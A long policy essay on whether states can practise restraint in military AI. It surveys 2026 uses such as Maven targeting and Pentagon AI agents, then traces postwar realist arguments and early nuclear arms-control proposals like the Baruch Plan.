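# Restraint in the Military Use of AI: Postwar Norms, Arms Races and Capabilities That Are Easy to Expand

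## What restraint means and what militaries now do with AI

Restraint in military affairs is a state's choice not to build, field or use a capability it could have. Governments have practised it with poison gas, biological weapons and nuclear warheads. Scholars and statesmen have urged them to show more restraint, partly for moral reasons and partly because national power was limited, so soldiers, money and steel used in one place were unavailable elsewhere. Artificial intelligence (AI) casts doubt on this second argument because an AI system is software, and an armed force that has one good copy can make another. By the end of 2026 the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Ukraine and others had put such software to military use. It is unclear whether the old reasons for restraint apply to it, or whether rivals could hold back together.

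### Holding back from what, and by what means

A state can decline to build a weapon, as Sweden did when it abandoned its work towards a nuclear bomb in the 1960s. It can also build a weapon but not field it, keeping it away from the units that would fight with it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off US surface ships, and many of the warheads went into storage ashore. A state can also have a weapon ready and not use it. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither fired it at the other's troops.

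These distinctions matter in practice because a government can put a check at each point, as US policy on autonomous weapons does. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, senior Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and commanders must then exercise judgment over its use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

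Limits also differ in where they come from. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, and the Soviet Union later built up a large secret programme. Nuclear war is limited by a shared norm. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, though the nuclear powers have accepted no treaty that forbids it outright. Blinding lasers are limited by a binding agreement, a 1995 protocol whose parties promised not to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted it before any army had brought such lasers into general service.

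Two old schools of thought disagree about which of these limits can last. Realism explains world politics by the power and interests of states that have no ruler above them. Realists expect a government to give up a useful weapon only when that serves its own interest, since nobody will rescue a state that disarms by mistake. Idealism holds that law, institutions and moral principle can govern relations between states. Idealists rely on treaties, courts and public opinion to do among states some of what police and judges do within a country.

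A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not they have written it into law. One sign of a norm is that governments that break it usually deny the act or make excuses for it. In an arms race, rivals respond to each other by raising their military strength faster than they otherwise would. It can begin between states that want only safety, because what makes one safer may make the other less safe (the security dilemma).

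### Why AI capability can be expanded

Most recent military AI relies on models. A model is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer passes an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the trained model means using the fixed weights to calculate an output from a new input, such as a satellite photograph or a page of text. Both training and running require computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in one long effort, while running it takes a little each time, for as long as anyone uses it.

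In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described plans for three sizes of data centre to a House subcommittee in May. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to local equipment and dialects. Portable units of up to one megawatt, carried on trucks and ships, would run the models near the fighting.

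A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips, whether or not they paid for the training. This makes AI an expandable capability, one whose holder can quickly get much more of it at low extra cost by copying software or adding computing power. Tank brigades and trained analysts are not expandable in this sense. The second hundred analysts, for example, take about as long to train as the first. In Iraq and Afghanistan, as Stanley put it, "scaling operations meant scaling people."

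The growth of AI agents inside the Pentagon gives a rough idea of how quickly military use of AI can expand. An agent is a model given instructions and software tools to carry out a task of several steps. In mid-May 2026 Stanley counted over 60,000 of them on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that the number had passed 100,000 by early July. That is an increase of roughly 40,000 in about seven weeks, faster than any personnel office could recruit as many clerks. The count does not show how many of the agents do anything useful, though, and each added agent still needs chips to run on. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that in September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, named secure compute as one of the department's biggest challenges.

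A Harvard study group noted in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* that general-purpose models have lowered the barrier to entry for smaller countries, which can license a model they could never afford to build.

### What armed forces used AI for in 2026

Much military use of AI is routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists logistics, intelligence analysis, maintenance, planning and personnel management. The best-documented cases are American, because US officials testify to Congress and speak at trade conferences. Those officials also run the programmes and want money for them, so their counts of users and targets are better evidence than their opinions of the programmes.

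The present wave of military AI began with intelligence analysis. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the firm's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The company Palantir develops the project's main product, a software platform called the Maven Smart System. In October 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the military was using the system to process about 6 million pages of text a day. At 300 pages each, 20,000 people could read that much in a day, although the page count does not measure what the software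 missed.

Target recommendation happens on the same screen. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. An operator selects one, and a ranking program proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The operator then chooses, orders the strike and watches the result. According to CSIS, about 20 people of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

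Maven faced a harder test than an exercise on 28 February 2026, when the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Harper, who cites Stanley, 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting "from days into seconds". In the same statement, Stanley gave a more modest figure, from weeks to hours, for coordinating targeting across the whole theatre. The statement contains no figure for mistaken strikes. Israel has also used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to help find targets, according to the Belfer Center paper.

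Maven also shows how quickly militaries can now field what they build. Harper reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, whereas a navy needs shipyards and a decade to double its fleet. Until 1 October, only certain Marine Corps commands could use Maven. According to Terrill, the Corps then signed a new licence that allowed every command, including the reserves, to have accounts.

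In cyber operations, the agents are newer and more closely supervised. US Army Cyber Command began building them in April 2026 for a few roles, such as data engineer, and by October it had planned an entire defensive team of agents. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said on 12 October that the command was using them in running, defending and attacking networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quotes him as adding that a human remained in the loop for all of this work, while staff decided each week which tasks the agents might do alone. US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters, requested $5 million for its main AI effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget documents cited in Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The NotPetya worm is an earlier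 warning about software that copies itself. In 2017 the Russian worm spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and did $10 billion of damage, as Paul Scharre recalls in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security.

Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's mid-2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, but a single small attack drone still occupies three to six people. Most of these drones are less intelligent than their reputation suggests. AI has taken over narrower jobs, chiefly recognising targets and helping with navigation. The paper is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. According to one passage, nobody has, and Russia's V2U comes closest; according to another, Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first claim deserves more weight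 because it names a drone and explains what is lacking, while the second is used to support an appeal for faster American experiments.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses public data from 2019 to 2024 to list 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities. It classes 14 of them as deployed, from seven countries including Turkey, Iran and Estonia. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a command for such weapons, though its creation is about a year away, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

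Planning has the longest history. According to the Belfer Center paper, the US military was using a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to arrange the transport of people and supplies in the 1990s. Its successors include a decision tool for supply and risk at US Indo-Pacific Command, which Stanley described in May 2026. In China, researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. US officials say much remains to be done in planning. Stanley said in September, as Harper reported, that the department was good at tactical uses but not yet good at connecting its supply chains for a war of 90 or 180 days.

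Far more people use military AI for office work than for anything else. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, and over 2 million people used it in a single week in September 2026 (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Users write memos, slides and award packages with it, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, and some doubt that it is more than a commercial office tool. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials had boasted of generating reports to Congress this way.

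### Weapons that choose and software that advises

Public argument about military AI tends to centre on autonomous weapons, which are only a small part of what militaries do with AI. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on these weapons classifies them by the role of the human operator. Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon can select and attack targets with no further human action ("human out of the loop"). If an operator can watch and halt the attack, the human is "on the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as many guided missiles, attacks only what a person has selected ("human in the loop"). The United States does not prohibit any of the three. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control. A commander may study the situation, decide to release the weapon,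 and let it select individual targets.

Maven, by contrast, only marks, ranks and recommends targets, and a person gives the order to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran campaign that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*).

Human approval of targets is a real limit, but a weaker one than it sounds. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people were working at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, which would be the most useful figure. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Human approval also depends on accurate information. On the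 first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Early findings relayed by TRT World pointed to outdated intelligence in a database that still listed the building as a military target. Whether AI played any part was in dispute.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that certain munitions switch between human-approved and autonomous modes during a mission, and that advisory software can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. They would therefore apply stricter oversight to any system in which machine learning contributes to decisions on lethal force, even as advice. CSIS makes a narrower proposal to count targeting software as a weapon once it can select and engage targets without a further human decision. The choice of rule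 affects which systems are restrained. A ban on weapons that pick their own targets, which diplomats have discussed at the United Nations since 2014, would not cover Maven, the cyber agents or the planning tools.

It would also not address how easily AI can be copied, which sets it apart from most earlier arms. Graham reported that the Pentagon's AI chief answered calls for slower development by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Governments said much the same about battleships and bombers. But a government with a limited number of battleships had a reason to use them sparingly, whatever its rivals did, and that reason is weaker for a government that can copy its AI analysts and planners. If the case for restraint depended on power being scarce, it is unclear how much of it still applies to AI.

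## The postwar case for using power sparingly, 1932 to 1965

Between 1932 and 1965 a small group of writers, most of them Americans or refugees from Germany, set out the reasons for restraint that scholars of foreign policy still cite. The realists among them distrusted international law, while the idealists wanted it to replace war. They gave five reasons for a strong state to hold back: its power is limited and must cover its commitments; nobody can foresee the results of force; strong states misjudge their own virtue; arms frighten other states into arming; and the use of force should follow rules that apply to everyone. Only the first depends directly on power being scarce. When hydrogen bombs made destructive power plentiful in the 1950s, the writers largely stopped applying that reason to nuclear weapons. They kept the others and added that the weapons had become too destructive to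 serve any purpose.

### Rules for everyone, and Carr's objection

The argument began over the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920 to settle disputes peacefully and act together against aggressors. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments went further and renounced war as an instrument of policy. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr at first shared the hopes behind the League. In 1923 he visited the Ruhr, a German industrial region that France had occupied to collect reparations, and heard accounts of atrocities and deportations. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Humility of Restraint* (2021), he predicted in 1932, as Japan was conquering Manchuria, that the League could not prevent war.

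The British historian E. H. Carr, a former diplomat, turned such doubts into a general criticism in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He called the League's supporters utopians and said they assumed that all states had the same interest in peace, so that any government that broke it was foolish or wicked. Carr answered that the existing peace suited the states that had benefited from its terms, chiefly Britain, France and the United States. The principles these states presented as universal were, in his words, "unconscious reflections of national policy". But he also thought realism was not enough on its own, because consistent realism offers no goal, emotional appeal, basis for moral judgment or reason to act.

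Leonard Woolf, whose earlier work had influenced British plans for the League, replied to Carr in 1940. He argued that the League's failure did not prove it had been bound to fail, and that policies based on power had failed too. Carr's own record supports Woolf. In his first edition, Carr treated the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Germany, as the nearest recent approach to settling a great dispute by peaceful change. He dropped the passage from the 1946 edition. But Woolf's reply does not refute Carr's main point, which is that a strong state can sincerely mistake what suits it for what is right and write that mistake into the rules.

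The idealists tried again in 1945, when fifty states signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June, three weeks before the first atomic test. In Article 2(4) they promised to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territory or independence. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action that the Security Council authorises. Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States can each veto the Council's decisions, so the Council cannot enforce the rule against them, even though it binds them too.

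Advocates of world government thought that this gap made the promise worthless. In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), Emery Reves argued that wars between cities and duchies had ended only when larger states brought them under one law, and that nations would have to do the same. By 1949 more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution to make world federation a goal of American policy. Niebuhr replied that year that the federalists had the order backwards, because a government draws its authority from a community whose members already trust one another, and no constitution can create that trust. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), the political scientist Hans Morgenthau similarly argued that lasting peace would need a world state and that the conditions for one did not exist. The two realists largely agreed with the federalists about what would end war,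 but disagreed with them about whether anyone could create it.

This case for restraint does not depend on military power being scarce. A state with a thousand divisions has the same duty not to attack its neighbour as a state with ten, although it can break that duty more safely.

### Commitments and the power to meet them

Walter Lippmann, the best-known American newspaper columnist of his day, argued in *U.S. Foreign Policy: Shield of the Republic* (1943) that power should be used sparingly because it is scarce. He wrote that a foreign policy consists in balancing a nation's commitments and its power, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". He called commitments that exceed a country's capabilities "insolvent", as quoted in Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024). His main example was the Philippines. The United States took on the defence of these distant islands in 1898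 but never built the forces to hold them, and Japan captured them in 1942.

Four years later Lippmann used the argument against containment, the policy of resisting Soviet expansion. The diplomat George Kennan, head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, had proposed it in an article signed "X". According to *Mr. X and Containment*, Lippmann predicted that the policy would commit the United States indefinitely to military holding actions all around the Soviet border and hand the initiative to Moscow, and he feared a "misuse of American power". Lippmann called containment a "strategic monstrosity" that would require Americans to prop up disreputable governments everywhere, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997).

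Kennan agreed with much of this. He regretted not having specified that only Western Europe and Japan had to be protected at all costs. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), his thinking moved in these years from assessing the Soviet threat to ranking American interests, because he believed that the threat was political and ideological rather than military. In 1948, Morgenthau included a version of Lippmann's principle among his rules for diplomats. He wrote that a state should define its objectives by its national interest and support them with adequate power.

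Scarcity restrained Washington only while officials believed that the supply of power was more or less fixed. A government whose commitments exceed its power can either cut the commitments or increase the power. In 1950 Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor at the Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret paper that recommended a large military build-up. NSC-68 argued that the American economy had produced far more in the Second World War than anyone had expected and could do so again. After the Korean War broke out that June, US military spending more than tripled in three years.

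Idealists and politicians also appealed to scarcity, usually as a reason to build fewer weapons. In Article 26 of the UN Charter, the members asked the Security Council to plan for peace with the "least diversion for armaments of the world's human and economic resources". President Dwight Eisenhower said in April 1953 that every gun and warship was in a sense a theft from people who were hungry and cold. Both objections were about the resources that weapons use, so they would not apply to a cheap weapon.

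### Ignorance, vanity and fear

Kennan gave the clearest account of why ignorance should restrain the use of force. In a 1959 essay on foreign policy and Christian conscience, extracts of which appear on the website *George F. Kennan on the Web*, he wrote from experience that far-reaching decisions almost never have the results the statesman intended. He concluded that a government should rely on sound principles and decent methods more than on its own foresight, since it can always know how it is acting even when it cannot know what will follow. In *American Diplomacy* (1951), based largely on lectures at the University of Chicago, he had used the First World War to illustrate the problem. The Allies fought for four years to defeat the Germany of 1913, he wrote, yet by 1951 a Germany like that, run by neither Nazis nor Communists, would not have seemed so bad. A reviewer in Partisan Review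 (1951) drew from the book the general rule that peace is an unstable balance and that, once it breaks, the forces released are "incalculable in their consequences".

Morgenthau called the right response prudence. In the second edition of *Politics Among Nations* (1954), he defined it as weighing the consequences of alternative actions and called it the supreme virtue in politics. By this standard, a statesman fails if he acts on a good principle without considering the consequences, or if he trusts a confident forecast.

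More power does not remove this kind of ignorance. Niebuhr (1952), in *The Irony of American History*, argued that the United States was less able to get its way at its strongest than it had been in its infancy, because the world in which it acted had grown faster than its strength. As a world power, it had to manage everyone's reactions to it as well as its own affairs. But ignorance is not always a reason to hold back. Niebuhr had given up pacifism in the 1930s because he came to think that doing nothing about Japan and Germany would have worse consequences than acting. Ignorance is a reason to prefer steps that a government can reverse, which rarely include the use of force.

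Niebuhr's main concern, though, was vanity. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he had argued that nations behave worse than the individuals in them. A person can sometimes give up an advantage for someone else, but a nation's leaders cannot freely sacrifice the interests of the citizens they represent. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Niebuhr thought democratic leaders had even less room for such sacrifice than autocrats. He also thought nations had little of the individual's capacity for self-criticism. The London Review of Books quotes his line that nations will always find it harder than individuals to see the beam in their own eye.

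By 1952 Niebuhr was applying this to American power. He called a situation ironic when a strength becomes a weakness because its owner relies on it too much. A European statesman had told him that Europeans were grateful for American protection but feared they would be "too impotent to correct you when you are wrong", while Americans would be too idealistic to correct themselves. On this view, great power is dangerous partly because it leaves no one else able to correct whoever holds it. Niebuhr also quoted the Puritan minister John Cotton, who advised giving mortals no more power than one is content to see them use, "for use it they will".

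Kennan saw the same fault in American diplomacy. He blamed a "legalistic-moralistic approach" that ran "like a red skein" through fifty years of policy (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2004). He argued that a country that goes to war for a universal principle tends to treat its enemy as a criminal and is then slow to settle for less than total victory. He wanted Americans to pursue their own interest without "delusions of superiority" (quoted from the lectures in Time's *The Perils of Idealism*). In 1954, Morgenthau likewise refused to equate any one nation's moral aspirations with the moral law.

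These realists still saw a role for morality. Morgenthau argued in 1948 that moral rules stop governments from taking some useful measures. Venice, by its own records, planned or attempted about 200 assassinations for foreign policy reasons between 1415 and 1525, and he thought modern governments had largely stopped considering such methods in peacetime. He also feared that nationalism and total war were weakening these limits. He held that interest guides foreign policy, but that some acts remain wrong even when they serve it.

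Abundance makes the problem of vanity worse, and Niebuhr came close to saying so. He argued that conflicts of power and pride arise at every level of "abundance", since desires grow along with the means of satisfying them. He was replying to followers of Thomas Jefferson and Karl Marx, who had supposed that people would stop fighting once there was enough for everyone. He mainly wanted America to show restraint in how it used its power, not to give it up. He criticised idealists who wanted to renounce power to keep their hands clean as sharply as those who thought a good cause excused anything.

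The remaining reason is fear, and in the 1932 book Niebuhr described how it spreads between states. A government keeps order at home by holding more force than anyone else in the country, but other countries see that force as a threat. Their fear adds to a desire for power that they already had. Niebuhr thought that France had dominated Germany after 1918 out of such a mixture, and he found no "sharp line" between defence and aggression.

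John Herz, another refugee from Germany, named this pattern the security dilemma in a January 1950 article in *World Politics*. He argued that because no authority stands above states, each must acquire power to protect itself from the others. The others cannot be sure of its motives, so they prepare for the worst. Their preparations then alarm the first state, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

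Niebuhr thought that nations want to dominate and that fear makes them worse. Herz thought uncertainty about a neighbour's intentions was enough to start the circle, whether people were peaceful or aggressive by nature. If Herz is right, states can weaken the dilemma by making their intentions easier to read. This would help less if Niebuhr is right, because some of the intentions revealed would be alarming. Herz later conceded that Hitler's policy did not fit the model. Hitler wanted conquest, and more British restraint would not have changed that. A government therefore has to judge whether a rival is frightened or greedy, and the model gives it little help with this.

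Herz tried to turn this diagnosis into a programme in *Political Realism and Political Idealism* (1951). He accepted the realists' claim that the security dilemma is a permanent fact of politics but rejected their usual conclusion that ideals are therefore useless. Under the name "realist liberalism", he proposed to keep liberal aims such as limiting force and protecting the weak, but to pursue them only through measures that take the dilemma into account, such as a balance of power. The book is stronger on why earlier idealists had failed than on what a foreign minister should do in practice, but it does show that realism and idealism were closer than Carr's labels suggest.

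Scarcity's only role in Herz's argument is to limit arming. Rivals who fear each other will keep arming until they can't afford more, so the security dilemma becomes more dangerous as arms become cheaper.

### When destructive power became plentiful

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to debate whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, or "super-bomb", which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949) records Kennan saying on 3 November that the United States was so far behind in conventional forces, and its planners so attracted to the atomic bomb, that its whole policy might become tied to that weapon. He asked what the super-bomb would achieve if the Russians saw no acceptable way out of the confrontation.

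Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested pausing development of the super-bomb for 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary", while the two sides tried to negotiate. He also asked whether the United States would really be at a disadvantage if only the Russians had the weapon, and nobody could tell him. Nitze wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who thought the super-bomb would bring no advantage. The only complete agreement on that subject was that the United States had to assume the Russians were working on the bomb too, as states in a security dilemma usually assume about their rivals.

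Kennan gave his own answer in a memorandum of 20 January 1950, much of which is about the purpose of war. He wrote that a government can use conventional weapons to bring people to accept a new political will because they leave the enemy the option of surrender, which weapons of mass destruction do not. He quoted a speech from Shakespeare's *Troilus and Cressida* in which power feeds appetite until appetite eats itself. His proposal limited building, fielding and use together. The United States would never use weapons of mass destruction first, and would hold only enough to make their use against it or its allies "suicidal folly", according to the extracts on *George F. Kennan on the Web*.

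His colleagues were not persuaded. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, objected to a draft of the paper. The draft treated the atomic bomb as morally different from other weapons that kill and maim, which he doubted. He thought the only way to prevent its use was to prevent war. He also saw no sense in giving up America's chief offensive weapon unless the Soviet Union made matching cuts in its army. The last objection was strong because Soviet land forces in Europe were much larger than the West's.

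Hickerson also assumed that the United States could keep a wide lead in atomic weapons, probably indefinitely. It kept a wide lead in numbers until well into the 1960s, but that lead lost much of its value once a smaller Soviet force could destroy American cities. The strategist Bernard Brodie had foreseen this in 1946, when he wrote that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck a country's economy, it would matter little that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000.

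Nitze was closer to Kennan than his later reputation suggests. Three days before Kennan's memorandum, he advised Acheson to begin studying the question on the presumption that nuclear weapons should be used only in retaliation, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. By April he had changed his mind. In the build-up paper, he and the other drafters rejected a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, arguing that the Soviet Union would take it as an admission of weakness and America's allies would feel abandoned.

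President Harry Truman had settled the main question by then. On 31 January, 11 days after Kennan's memorandum, he told David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. His letter, archived online as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (Truman, 1950), left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Department of Defense.

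The weapons soon stopped being scarce. The US stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to about 18,600 in 1960 and 31,000 in 1965. The weapons also became more powerful. The United States tested a full thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one in 1953. The American Castle Bravo test in March 1954 released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away.

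This growth happened partly because nuclear weapons were cheap. Six months after his speech about guns and hunger, Eisenhower, who was keenly aware that money was scarce, approved a strategy that relied on nuclear weapons because they cost less than large armies, and he built more of them. Looking back on this choice in *The Illusion of Nuclear Security*, Kennan (1981) wrote that Americans had been unable or unwilling, for domestic reasons, to keep up adequate conventional forces, and had embraced the bomb as a route to absolute security. In his account, they then came to believe that the more of these weapons they had, the safer they were.

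The writers who wanted restraint could no longer argue that the country would run out of power, so they argued that it had too much. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists and scholars also signed it. They warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, so governments had to give up war. Banning the bomb would help but would not be enough, because each side would start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as fighting began. The officials at Acheson's 1949 meeting had reached much the same conclusion: under any system of control, a major war would become atomic within about two and a half years. Those officials continued to prepare for such a war. Russell and Einstein asked governments to find peaceful ways to settle every dispute, but did not explain who would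 make them do so.

Kennan did not go as far as renouncing war, but in BBC lectures in 1957 he called the hydrogen bomb "a sterile and hopeless weapon", which might deter its own use for a time but could not serve any constructive policy. His critics thought he had made the moral question too easy. *Liberty or Death*, a reply to his 1959 essay, grants that nuclear war is beyond any moral justification but objects that Kennan left out the political consequences of refusing to fight one. That objection is fair against a government that disarms alone, but weaker against Kennan's 1950 proposal, under which the United States would have kept enough weapons to retaliate.

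Other realists looked for a way to make nuclear weapons usable. Henry Kissinger argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) that the United States should prepare to fight limited nuclear wars, because a threat of total destruction would not deter small attacks. *Civilization and Foreign Policy*, a review essay on American writers of the period, raises the question of whether some of them understood anything except power. Kissinger's plan was weak in practice because both sides would have to agree on the limits while fighting, and neither could be sure the other would keep to them.

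Herz argued in a 1957 article and a 1959 book that the bomb had undermined the state. For three centuries, he wrote, people had accepted the authority of states because states could protect them behind a hard shell of frontiers and fortresses. Bombers and missiles could pass over that shell. A government could now destroy any enemy but could not protect anyone, even its own citizens, so more power no longer brought more safety. Herz hoped that this would lead states to adopt a universal idea of their interests. In 1968 he partly withdrew the argument because states had proved more durable than he expected.

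Morgenthau made the most thorough revision. In "Death in the Nuclear Age" (1961), he argued that people had been able to accept death in war because others would survive to remember them and continue what they had died for. A nuclear war might leave no survivors to do so. "The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy" (1964) described four problems in nuclear policy. Governments threatened to use force but were paralysed by the fear of having to use it. They sought a way to fight a nuclear war without its obvious results. They raced to build weapons while trying to stop the race. They also relied on alliances, although no ally could be certain that another would risk its own destruction to help. He thought all four problems came from treating nuclear weapons as a larger quantity of ordinary force. A state can weigh the damage of a war fought with ordinary weapons against what it hopes to gain,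 but no gain could be worth the damage of a full nuclear war.

Morgenthau also thought that a nuclear arms race, unlike a conventional one, should have a natural stopping point. An army can nearly always use more guns, so only cost limits a conventional race. A nuclear force is large enough once it can destroy the enemy after absorbing the worst possible attack, and anything beyond that is waste. Having plenty of weapons could therefore be a reason to stop building more, if governments recognised when they had enough. By the early 1960s, he also believed that an authority above the nation state would have to control nuclear weapons, which brought him closer to the federalists he had once corrected.

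This argument from excess depends on hydrogen bombs destroying whatever they hit and on the other side being able to strike back. It would not apply to a form of power that was equally plentiful but let its holder win without being ruined, and AI might prove to be one. Even with hydrogen bombs, the argument did more to limit the use of the weapons than their production. By 1965 the United States had about a hundred times as many warheads as when Kennan wrote his memorandum, and it had fired none of them in war.

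## How nuclear rivals came to limit themselves, 1945 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to control atomic bombs in 1946, when only the United States had them. By 1972 each side had thousands of warheads, and they agreed to limit their long-range missiles and the defences against them. The planners of 1946 had wanted to take the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry out of national hands, but the negotiators of 1972 settled for capping what each side could count by satellite. This kind of limit suits missile silos, which are large, expensive and slow to build, but not germ weapons. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on germ weapons in 1972 and secretly broke it.

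### The plan for an atomic authority

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out a policy on atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance. Most of the work of making reactor fuel is also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want such dull work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also soon know less than the people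 they were watching.

The consultants' alternative relied on the fact that atomic explosives required uranium and rich deposits were rare. An international Atomic Development Authority would own all the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, it would be a violation whatever their purpose. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

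The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries in case the scheme failed. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs and keep up. The scheme let nations run reactors on "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that no such fuel is possible.

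President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress would accept him. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

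On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By early 1947 it was a dead letter, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

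The veto took up much of the public argument but mattered little. Acheson and Walter Lippmann both saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would decide whether to fight it regardless of the voting rules. The order of the steps in each side's plan was a real obstacle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its ore and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

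Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other's weak points, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have found in arms control generally. Stalin would not let foreign inspectors move freely around his country, and the Americans would not have trusted a scheme without them.

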